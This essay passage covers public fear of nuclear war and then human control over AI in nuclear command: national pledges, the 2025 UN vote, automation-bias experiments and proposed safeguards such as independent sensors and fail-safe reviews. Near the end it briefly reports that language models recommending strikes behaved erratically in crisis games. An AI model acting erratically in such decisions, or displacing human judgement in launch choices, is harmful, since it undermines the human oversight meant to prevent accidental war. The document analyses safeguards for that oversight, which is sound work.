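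Interest then faded until the late 1970s, when the psychiatrists John Mack and William Beardslee gave questionnaires to 1,143 high school students in three American cities. Most of the students were concerned about some aspect of the nuclear threat, and few had talked to their parents about it. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) later described the weaknesses of this work. The sample was not systematic, and every question was about nuclear matters, so students knew what interested the researchers. One question asked how the threat of nuclear war had affected them, which encourages students to come up with effects.

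Later researchers hid the subject among others or let young people name their own worries. Beardslee's review gives these results:

| Survey | What researchers asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago area, 1983–84 | Problems facing the world | About 20% named nuclear war or nuclear energy |
| Toronto, 1984 | Three greatest worries | 51% named war and peace |
| Finland, early 1980s | Three main fears | 81% named war |
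| California, 1983 | A rating for each of 20 possible worries | 58% were worried or very worried about nuclear war |

Leading questions can't explain all the reported fear, since half the Toronto students and most of the Finnish ones mentioned war without being prompted. But the figures ranged from 20 to 81 per cent, depending heavily on the place and the wording of the question. In California, nuclear war ranked third among worries, after a parent's death and bad grades.

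The best evidence of change over time comes from Jerald Bachman's yearly surveys of more than 16,000 American students in their final year of high school. The share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7 per cent in 1976 to 31 per cent in 1982, and girls showed a similar rise. Mack told Congress that the arms race was to blame. *The Children Against Nukes*, an opinion piece in Crisis Magazine, blamed the nuclear freeze campaign and accused it of using children's fear to win support. The arms race and the campaign both grew in those years, so the surveys can't separate their effects.

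### Did the worry depend on class?

Robert Coles, a Harvard psychiatrist, thought questionnaires were a poor way to learn what troubled a child. According to The Harvard Crimson, he interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each, and another 200 about five times each. He found real fear of the bomb among some well-off children, but black children in the Roxbury district of Boston talked about drugs, alcohol and a future without work. Coles suspected that children often repeated to interviewers what they had just seen on television.

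Beardslee replied that Coles had not explained how he chose the children, and that Bachman's much larger surveys suggested the opposite. In 1982, 46 per cent of final-year black students agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be humanity's fate in their lifetime, compared with 34 per cent of white students. Students who didn't plan to go to college were also more pessimistic than those who did.

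Both may be partly right, because they measured different things. In Escalona's sample, all of the upper-middle-class children mentioned war, compared with 62 per cent of the lower-middle-class children and 39 per cent of the poorest (excluding a very pessimistic group from Harlem). Yet the poor children who mentioned it were at least as pessimistic as the rest. Children with more urgent problems may seldom think about nuclear war but still say they expect one when a survey raises the subject. The wealthier children also wrote longer answers, some of them whole essays, which gave them more chances to mention war.

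Beardslee found no study showing that fear of nuclear war did children serious psychological harm, and no large study that had tried to show it. In California, the most worried students scored better on self-esteem and adjustment than the others and were more hopeful that people could prevent a war. But Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger (1987), in *The psychosocial impact and developmental implications of the threat of nuclear war*, found that among 270 Midwestern adolescents, those who felt most threatened were also the most pessimistic about their own future. Worry could be a sign of distress in some children and of a healthy interest in the world in others.

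### Psychic numbing

Fiske's review reports that most people rarely worried about nuclear war, which seems to contradict how they rated the risk. In a Pittsburgh survey, people on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three, and about 70 per cent of Americans thought their chances of surviving one were poor. Fiske compares this to a cancer diagnosis with a one-in-three chance of death, which would greatly upset most people.

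The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied survivors of Hiroshima, explained such calm as "psychic numbing", in which people shut off their feelings about a danger too terrible to face. Antinuclear campaigners such as Helen Caldicott used the idea to explain why so many people seemed untroubled. Coles objected that the idea implied calm people were psychologically deficient.

The idea is also hard to test in this form, because if frightened people are evidence of fear and calm people are evidence of numbing, no survey answer could count against it. Newcomb's questionnaire includes a score for nuclear denial, but an optimist and a person suppressing fear could give the same answers.

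Researchers could make the idea testable by predicting how numb people differ from people who are simply unconcerned. For example, numb people might avoid news about nuclear weapons, or their hearts might race at pictures of Hiroshima even though they reported feeling nothing. Fiske cites one finding that fits Lifton's view. Americans mostly described nuclear war in abstract terms and mentioned ruined buildings more than injured people, while Hiroshima survivors talked almost entirely about human suffering. But the difference could also be because few Americans had seen a bombed city.

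Fiske offers a simpler explanation for the calm. Most people don't think about nuclear war often and don't believe they can do anything about it, so constant worry would achieve nothing. Researchers who spend their careers on the subject may also overestimate how much it disturbs everyone else. This explanation doesn't assume that people are suppressing fear, which is a reason to prefer it until someone finds evidence that they are.

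### Mental health

The strongest study of long-term effects, *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004), followed Finnish teenagers for five years. In the six weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991, 1,518 students at ten high schools filled in a questionnaire on how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. Of the 1,493 respondents, 47 per cent agreed to a follow-up. In 1995, 92 per cent of those still eligible completed the General Health Questionnaire, a standard test for signs of anxiety, depression and similar problems. The study analysed 626 of them.

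| Fear of nuclear war before the Gulf War | People | Share above the test's threshold in 1995 | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% | 1 |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.35 |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.01 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of something in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of 2 means that the most fearful students had twice the odds of having problems, not that they were twice as likely to have them. Before any adjustment, they were about 1.7 times as likely. The result for the middle group could easily be due to chance.

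A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. For instance, an anxious teenager is more likely to fear nuclear war and to have mental health problems later. Poikolainen and colleagues considered many possible confounders, including sex, social class, self-esteem, bad experiences and social support. Only two had a significant effect: a general tendency to be anxious, and a habit of handling stress in immature ways, such as denial or blaming others. Adjusting for both reduced the odds ratio only from 2.27 to 2.01, which suggests that they explain little of the link.

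The students didn't take the General Health Questionnaire at the start, so some of the problems found in 1995 may have been there before. Poikolainen and colleagues removed 23 people who had used mental health services by 1991, but many distressed teenagers never see a professional. The analysis also included no other fears, such as illness or a parent's death, so it can't show that the link with later problems is specific to fear of nuclear war. The people who agreed to the follow-up seemed similar to the rest, apart from having slightly more physical symptoms. Poikolainen and colleagues accept that the fear may be only a sign of an existing vulnerability.

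Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 prompted new surveys. For *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022) asked 3,091 adults in mid-March to rate their worry about nuclear war from 0 to 4. Each extra point was associated with 1.22 times the odds of probable depression and 1.54 times the odds of probable anxiety. About 23 per cent of the sample had probable depression, and for someone with that chance, one more point of worry would correspond to a chance of about 27 per cent.

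When Hajek and colleagues adjusted for anxiety about the coronavirus, the odds ratio between fear of nuclear war and depression fell from 1.22 to 1.14. That removes about a third of the link on the logarithmic scale used in such models, though they call the reduction slight. Some people may be more anxious about everything. Fear of a conventional war had almost the same link with depression, with an odds ratio of 1.25, and people who feared one kind of war usually feared the other. The survey therefore provides little evidence about nuclear weapons in particular.

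In March and April 2022, Riad and colleagues surveyed 591 students at Czech universities. About 42 per cent said they often felt depressed about the possibility of nuclear war (50 per cent of women and 28 per cent of men). Students who felt this way had higher scores for general anxiety and depression, though the links were moderate. Riad and colleagues recruited through social media and student groups, so students already worried about the war may have been more likely to respond.

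Surveys taken at one moment can't show what causes such links, because at least three explanations fit the same results. Fear of nuclear war could make people depressed. Depression could make the future look more dangerous, as Hajek and colleagues acknowledge. Or something else could cause both, such as money problems or an anxious temperament. Similarly, the Czech students who checked the war news every couple of hours were the most anxious, but the news may have made them anxious, or they may have checked it more because they were already anxious.

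Newer polls on expectations of war, such as the Politico poll of February 2026, don't settle this either, because someone can expect a war without being anxious or depressed about it.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

Cause and effect are easier to separate when an event frightens people whether or not they were already anxious, as one did in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. At 8.07 a.m., during a period of tension with North Korea, people across the state received an alert on their phones, televisions and radios warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It told them to seek shelter and added, "This is not a drill." According to *Ballistic Missile Threat Inbound. This Is Not a Drill*, state legislator Matthew LoPresti told CNN that he sat in the bathtub with his children and prayed.

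The emergency agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. The mistake happened during a drill at a shift change, when an employee believed the attack was real. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, list several weaknesses that made the mistake worse. One person could send the alert, whereas a US nuclear launch needs two people to act together. The agency's plan for the drill also had no procedure for telling the public that the danger was over.

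Murthy and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied 5,880 original tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked if it was real and expressed fear. Afterwards they were still emotional, and many were angry at the delay, said they hadn't known how to take shelter, or doubted that they could trust the next warning. The researchers sorted the tweets by theme, which involves some judgement, and did not measure how common each reaction was in the population.

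Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver of the University of California, Irvine, could measure change better because they followed the same people before and after Hawaii's false missile alert. They analysed more than a million tweets from almost 15,000 users who followed Hawaiian organisations, from six weeks before the alert to three weeks after. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* reports that many people's anxiety lasted for days after they learned there was no missile. According to the British Psychological Society, the effect was strongest among people who had seemed least anxious beforehand.

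This is good evidence that a believable warning of attack causes anxiety, since the users' earlier moods can't have caused the alert. The finding about the calmest users is less certain, because people selected for unusually low anxiety in one period tend to score closer to average in the next, even if nothing happens. The words in tweets are also an indirect measure of anxiety, since people discussing a frightening event will use frightened words. And a few days of anxiety after an alarm are very different from years of worry about a war that doesn't come, so the study can't confirm the Finnish result.

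### Saving less for a future that may not come

The economist Joel Slemrod looked for effects of nuclear fear in people's finances. People save mostly to spend later or to leave money to their heirs, and a nuclear war could make both impossible. In Slemrod (1982), *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, a person divides spending between now and a later period about thirty years away. In a simple version of the model:

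share of lifetime wealth kept for later = w ÷ (1 + w), where w = 0.75 × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance of dying in a nuclear war before the later period, and 0.75 is the value of later spending compared with spending now. With no risk of war, the person keeps 43 per cent for later. With a 10 per cent risk, the share falls to 40 per cent.

Slemrod tested this on the United States from 1948 to 1979 using the clock published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, whose editors move its hands closer to midnight when they think nuclear war is more likely. A move from twelve minutes to two was associated with a fall of about 1.7 percentage points in the private saving rate, which averaged about 10 per cent. The test rests on only eight moves of the clock, and the editors' opinion may differ from the public's.

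Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 20 wealthy countries using Gallup polls from 1981 to 1984. The paper measured fear by the share of people who thought there was at least an even chance of a world war within ten years. After allowing for income growth, the age of the population and pensions, Slemrod found that a share 10 percentage points higher was associated with a saving rate 4.1 points lower. The journal version (Slemrod, 1990) covers 19 countries and gives the same estimate.

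Fear of nuclear war could plausibly reduce saving, but not by this much. If only the extra 10 per cent of people changed their behaviour, each would have to cut saving by 41 per cent of income to lower the national rate by 4.1 points, yet the average saving rate in these countries was only about 15 per cent. The poll might instead reflect a smaller rise in fear across the whole population, but then everyone would have to react strongly to it.

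The estimate also depends on Slemrod's choice to give larger countries more weight. When every country counted equally, the effect fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. Twenty countries are too few to rule out that other differences between them, such as how easily people can borrow, explain the result.

Slemrod's estimate fits American history after 1983 poorly. Between the end of 1983 and 1989, the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of world war fell from 52 to 29 per cent. By that estimate, the fall should have raised private saving by about 9 percentage points, roughly doubling it. But Dobrescu, Kotlikoff and Motta report in *Why Aren't Developed Countries Saving?* that American national saving fell from 9 per cent of national income in 1970 to 2 per cent in 2006. National saving includes the government's, and other causes could have hidden some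 of the effect of reduced fear, but an effect that large should be easier to see.

Evidence about individuals avoids some of these problems. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and planned to save less, even after the study adjusted for many economic, demographic and psychological differences. This supports a link, but pessimists may save less for reasons the surveys missed. *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings* (Russett, 1994) also found a negative effect on saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993. Fear of nuclear war may well have reduced saving a little, but the 4.1-point figure is not a reliable estimate of the effect.

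### When fear leads to action

In the early 1980s, 77 per cent of Americans wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals, but hardly any wrote to a politician, gave money or signed a petition. Fiske found that the people who did act differed from the rest more in how often they thought about nuclear war and whether they believed they could make a difference than in how they felt about it.

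| Group | Can citizens help prevent a nuclear war? | Could they survive one? | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | No | No | Little worry and no action |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Letters, donations and campaigning |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Shelters and stores of food |

Survivalists reported little worry even though they thought war was likely, perhaps because they had a plan. But in the Czech survey, the 9 per cent of students who had stockpiled food, fuel or other essentials were more anxious than the rest. Preparing might calm some people, or the most frightened people might be more likely to prepare.

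*The Day After*, the 1983 television film that depressed Reagan, was an unplanned test of whether fear alone makes people act. Researchers ran dozens of studies of its effects. People thought about nuclear war more, pictured it as even worse and, in some studies, worried more. They did not change their views on arms control or defence spending, and they did not flood the White House with calls. Some contacted antinuclear groups, mainly for information. The extra attention faded within weeks. People who hadn't watched the film also thought about nuclear war more, so the publicity may have mattered more than the film.

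Attention also rises and falls with events. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* found that Americans worried more about a world war when there were threats and troop movements, and less when things seemed calm. This supports Mueller's point that public anxiety hasn't followed the size of the arsenals. Campaigners therefore have the most public attention during a crisis, when governments may have little time for long-term reforms.

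Fiske concludes that a frightening message should also give people something to do that they believe will work. The surveys of young people fit this advice. In Toronto, the students who were most afraid of nuclear war also felt they had more influence over politics, while those who reported no fear felt the most helpless. But these are also correlations, and a sense of influence could make fear easier to admit, or political activity could keep the danger in mind.

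### Fear of AI-controlled weapons

The surveys of anxiety, saving and protest described here covered nuclear war in general, and most date from long before modern AI, so they can't show whether AI's involvement in launch decisions makes the fear worse. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment in Britain comes closer. Citizens, though not MPs, thought nuclear use was more likely when AI controlled the launch, but the experiment didn't measure their distress.

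AI in launch decisions could make the public either less or more likely to act. People might feel more helpless if they thought nobody could reason with the system making the decision, and Fiske's evidence suggests that helpless people seldom act. But AI could also give them a clearer demand than "prevent nuclear war", such as a law that keeps launch decisions with people. Researchers could test this by describing the same crisis with either a human or a machine in control, then measuring anxiety, sense of influence and willingness to sign a petition. Following the same people for several weeks would show whether any effect remains after the initial fear fades.

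## What human control over nuclear weapons requires

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted, in some form, that people must stay in control of nuclear launches. It is less clear what these states must do to keep that promise, because a person can give the final order and still depend on software for everything they know about the attack.

### The pledges

| Date | Who | Key wording | Legal weight |
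|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Political commitment |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| December 2024 | US Congress, in the defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | US law, but a statement of policy with no penalty attached |
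| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | Not binding |
| November 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Spoken account only |
| December 2026 | 75 parties to the nuclear ban treaty | A call for nuclear-armed states to ensure human control | Not binding on those states |

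The United States, Britain and France repeated their 2022 commitment in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a statement to a UN committee. The American and Chinese wording from 2024 appears in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the resolution in the table. Assembly resolutions generally have no legal force, but they can help establish norms, according to Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition*.

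The two newest pledges are also the weakest. Bessent described the understanding between Trump and Xi in a television interview on 20 November, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. The ban treaty's parties made their call on 4 December, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

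The differences in wording matter in hard cases. In Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, a president would choose responses in peacetime, and a computer would later match an attack to one of them and launch. A supporter could argue that this satisfies the 2024 statement, because a person made the decision in advance. The automatic mode would be harder to reconcile with the American law, which expects people to carry out the president's decision, or with the 2022 commitment, which covers carrying out a decision as well as making it.

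A president could personally order a launch after reading a summary in which software has mistaken an exercise for an attack. The 2024 statement would allow this because it covers only the decision. The 2022 commitment also covers actions "critical to informing" a decision, which should surely include judging whether a warning is real. But "involvement" could mean little more than glancing at a screen, and each government decides for itself which actions are critical.

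Bessent's version is broader than the others because it also covers conventional operations. But it requires only that a human be "involved", and in the same interview he spoke of military decisions that the AI itself makes.

### Why the nuclear states rejected the resolution

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine countries that voted against it have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic as the other three. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a Singapore research institute.

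Mexico, which proposed the text, had tried to make it easy to accept. Its delegate pointed out in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that the text set up no new process and had no effect on the UN budget. Egypt voted for it but complained that Mexico had given up much of the text's original ambition and that the nuclear states still refused to support it.

The United States, Britain and France said that the Assembly's resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They have a point, since it lists only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, and doesn't mention that AI could reduce false alarms. Australia also wanted more balance but supported the resolution. Lack of balance is a weak reason for the three countries to vote against a demand so close to their own policy. They may have been more worried about its scope, although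 they didn't say so. The Assembly demanded human control over whole command systems, while their own pledge covers only critical actions.

The American vote may also reflect a wider dislike of international rules on AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general because it could lead to a "global governance regime". It had supported a similar one a year earlier.

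Russia called the nuclear resolution premature. Its delegate said that countries had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any commitment would be open to different interpretations. Russia also wanted the subject discussed as part of strategic stability in general, mainly among nuclear-armed states. The lack of agreed definitions is the most serious objection to the text. Switzerland, which supported the text, made a similar point when it said that the text didn't consider what is particular about human control of nuclear weapons (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). But unclear terms are also a good reason to start talks, and Russia's delegate offered no definitions.

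India abstained. Its delegate said humans would take any Indian decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI could improve command systems and that countries shouldn't stigmatise a whole technology.

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026. On 3 November Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was still promoting the initiative, but La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026) mentions no second vote, and there may not have been one by early December. Governments also discussed military AI in Geneva in June, but only in an informal consultation. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) calls it the first such meeting under UN auspices. The five-yearly conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where the three Western powers first made their pledge, ended in May without consensus, as Jiji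 Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports.

### Why approving the final order may not be enough

Suppose intelligence agencies produce 400 reports during a crisis, and 20 of them suggest that the enemy is preparing to attack. A program picks the ten most urgent reports for the president. Because it has learned to treat alarming reports as urgent, all ten point to an attack. Every report is genuine, and the president is free to do nothing. But the president has seen only alarming reports, which make up 5 per cent of the total.

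Software that ranks options can limit which ones leaders consider. If it lists several kinds of strike first and "wait for confirmation" ninth, a president with ten minutes to decide may never discuss waiting. A program can also misclassify evidence, for example by labeling a routine movement of missile launchers as preparation for war.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that it isn't clear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has left them so little time that they have to rely on it. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments set clear limits. Liao also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an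 AI error could start or escalate a war. That criticism is fair, since examples like the one about the 400 reports show how an error could matter but not how often it would.

A stricter test of human control is whether the person could have discovered that the machine was wrong. They would need some information that hadn't passed through the same software and enough time to examine it. They would also need to be free to reject a warning without first proving it false.

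The 2026 strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, is a disputed example from conventional war. Press reports citing US officials have blamed it on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir, whose Maven system supported the air campaign, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November.

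### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have measured how readily people accept a machine's mistakes, though mostly outside the military. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. It was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or gave advice that contradicted the gauges, which were completely reliable.

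| Situation | Students with the computer | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| The computer missed an event | Noticed 59% of events | Noticed 97% of the same events |
| The computer gave wrong advice | Followed it about 65% of the time | Not applicable |

In a warning centre, the first kind of mistake would be missing a real attack that the software hadn't reported, and the second would be accepting a false alarm. If officers did no better than these students, human approval would stop only about one in three false alarms. Trained officers would probably do better with so much at stake, but they would also be under far more stress and might have gone years without seeing the system make a serious mistake.

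Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, learned what a human analyst or an AI system had concluded, and could then change their answer. Their responses depended partly on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

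In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer's judgement worse by replacing distrust with overconfidence. But Horowitz and Kahn didn't assign people to different amounts of training, so other differences between the groups could explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public who faced no consequences for a mistake.

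In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a computer's wrong advice, but no better at noticing events that the computer had missed. They also found that two-person crews made both kinds of mistake as often as individuals did.

This second result matters for nuclear command, which relies heavily on two people acting together. The two-person rule protects well against one officer acting alone, but much less well against a mistake that both officers share. If two officers each accepted 65 per cent of false alarms, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept the same false alarm only about 42 per cent of the time. If they looked at the same screen and trusted it for the same reasons, the figure could stay close to 65 per cent.

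Changing how software presents its advice may help more. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people a task about choosing healthier food, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some versions made people think for themselves first, for instance by asking for their answer before showing the AI's. People who used these versions accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation. They also liked these versions less, which might tempt a military to drop them.

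A warning centre could easily copy this method, although choosing food is very different from judging a missile warning. Each officer could record a judgement from the sensor data before seeing the software's output. This would take up some of the few minutes available, but it would also show how often the officers' judgements differed from that output. None of these experiments tested serving officers on nuclear warnings, so their percentages shouldn't be used to estimate the risk of war.

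### Comparing the safeguards

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. The main candidate safeguards address different failures.

| Safeguard | What it could prevent | Main cost | Could another state verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | One software fault that makes two sensors seem to agree | Duplicate data links and staff | Partly; it could see radars and track satellites, but not data links |
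| Separate warning and advice | Advice that treats an uncertain warning as a fact | A second team and some lost time | Hardly at all |
| Tests before deployment | Faults that show up in test conditions | Delay, and new tests after each update | Only with access to secret software |
| Fail-safe reviews | Weaknesses that fall between several offices | Money, and the risk of leaks | It could read a published summary, but not check the repairs |
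| More decision time | A launch based on an alarm that officers would soon have disproved | Forces that can survive an attack, or a greater risk of losing silo missiles | Partly, if the change involves hardware |
| Bans on particular uses | The specific danger each ban covers | Lost benefits and disputes over definitions | Very difficult |

A military can use AI and still keep independent sensors, because a command post can receive the sensors' direct feeds alongside the software's output. But officers would have to practise reading those feeds, or they would probably ignore them in an emergency.

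To separate warning from advice, one team would estimate how likely it was that an attack was real, and another would use different software to prepare options for responding. The second team would have to show the estimate alongside its options. In the earlier Bayes example, matching alarms from satellites and radar on a calm day meant a 49 per cent chance of attack. Listing the options under the heading "attack under way" would hide the 51 per cent chance that there was no attack. This safeguard would fail if both teams' software relied on the same AI model, because both programs could then share its mistakes.

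Tests can provide strong evidence about ordinary faults. By the rule of three, 300 realistic tests without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below 1 per cent. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 such tests. But these figures apply only to situations like those in the tests, which can't include a real mass attack. Testers should therefore also give the system false data and withhold data from it, as an enemy might. Another difficulty, according to Williams, is that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

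A fail-safe review is a regular, independent examination of nuclear and related systems for ways they could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In the early 1990s Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the UN, ran one for the Pentagon that led the Navy to add coded locks to the launch systems on its missile submarines. Williams thinks AI calls for a new kind of review, because older ones could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

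Reviews are attractive because they can cover intelligence software and other systems outside NC3 that still influence a launch decision. Experts in the 2024 forecasting survey expected reviews to reduce the risk more than most of the other policies. But a review is useful only if someone acts on it, and NORAD did not get funding for the separate test computer it had requested until after the 1979 false alarm.

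More decision time is the only safeguard on the list that helps with almost any false alarm, including one caused entirely by people. Crews took several minutes to dismiss the alarms of 1979 and 1995, so five extra minutes could let a leader learn that a warning is false before acting on it. A government can gain this time by relying more on submarines and planning to wait for confirmation, though this is harder for countries with many silo missiles. Extra time helps little if everyone spends it looking at the same misleading display.

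Bans work best when the forbidden use is easy to recognise. A rule that no software may authorise a launch is fairly clear, but a rule against AI in "decision support" would be much vaguer, because it could cover anything from a language model that recommends targets to a program that sorts email. A broad ban could also remove software that catches false alarms. Narrow bans would keep more of the benefits, and a ban on language models recommending nuclear strikes is a good place to start because these models have behaved erratically in crisis games.

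### Verification

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit bases and count missiles and warheads. Software is much harder to inspect. An inspector who watches an officer turn a key can't tell whether the system also has a mode that needs no officer. A government could show its code, but that might help an enemy find weaknesses in it, and engineers could install a different version after the inspector left. The General Assembly asked only that nuclear states publish their policies and voluntarily report on how they carry them out.

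The lack of verification matters less for a ban on automated launch than for bans on AI in intelligence or targeting. A secret dead hand deters nobody, so a government has less reason to break a launch ban in secret, though it might still do so to reassure its own leaders. Secret AI in intelligence or targeting could give a military an advantage in speed, so governments are more likely to cheat on those bans, which are also harder for outsiders to check.

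Several of the other safeguards don't depend on verification. A country that keeps its sensors independent, tests its software and reviews its command system is less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever its rivals do. Its rivals benefit too, so they have no reason to object. A safeguard such as keeping warheads apart from missiles would make a country's own forces slower or easier to destroy, so its government has more reason to insist that rivals do the same. This separation is also one of the easier changes to inspect, because warheads are physical objects.

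Governments could at least explain their procedures for software to each other and agree on what their promises about it mean. The United States and China could begin by writing down what Trump and Xi agreed and stating whether it covers warning and advice as well as the launch order.
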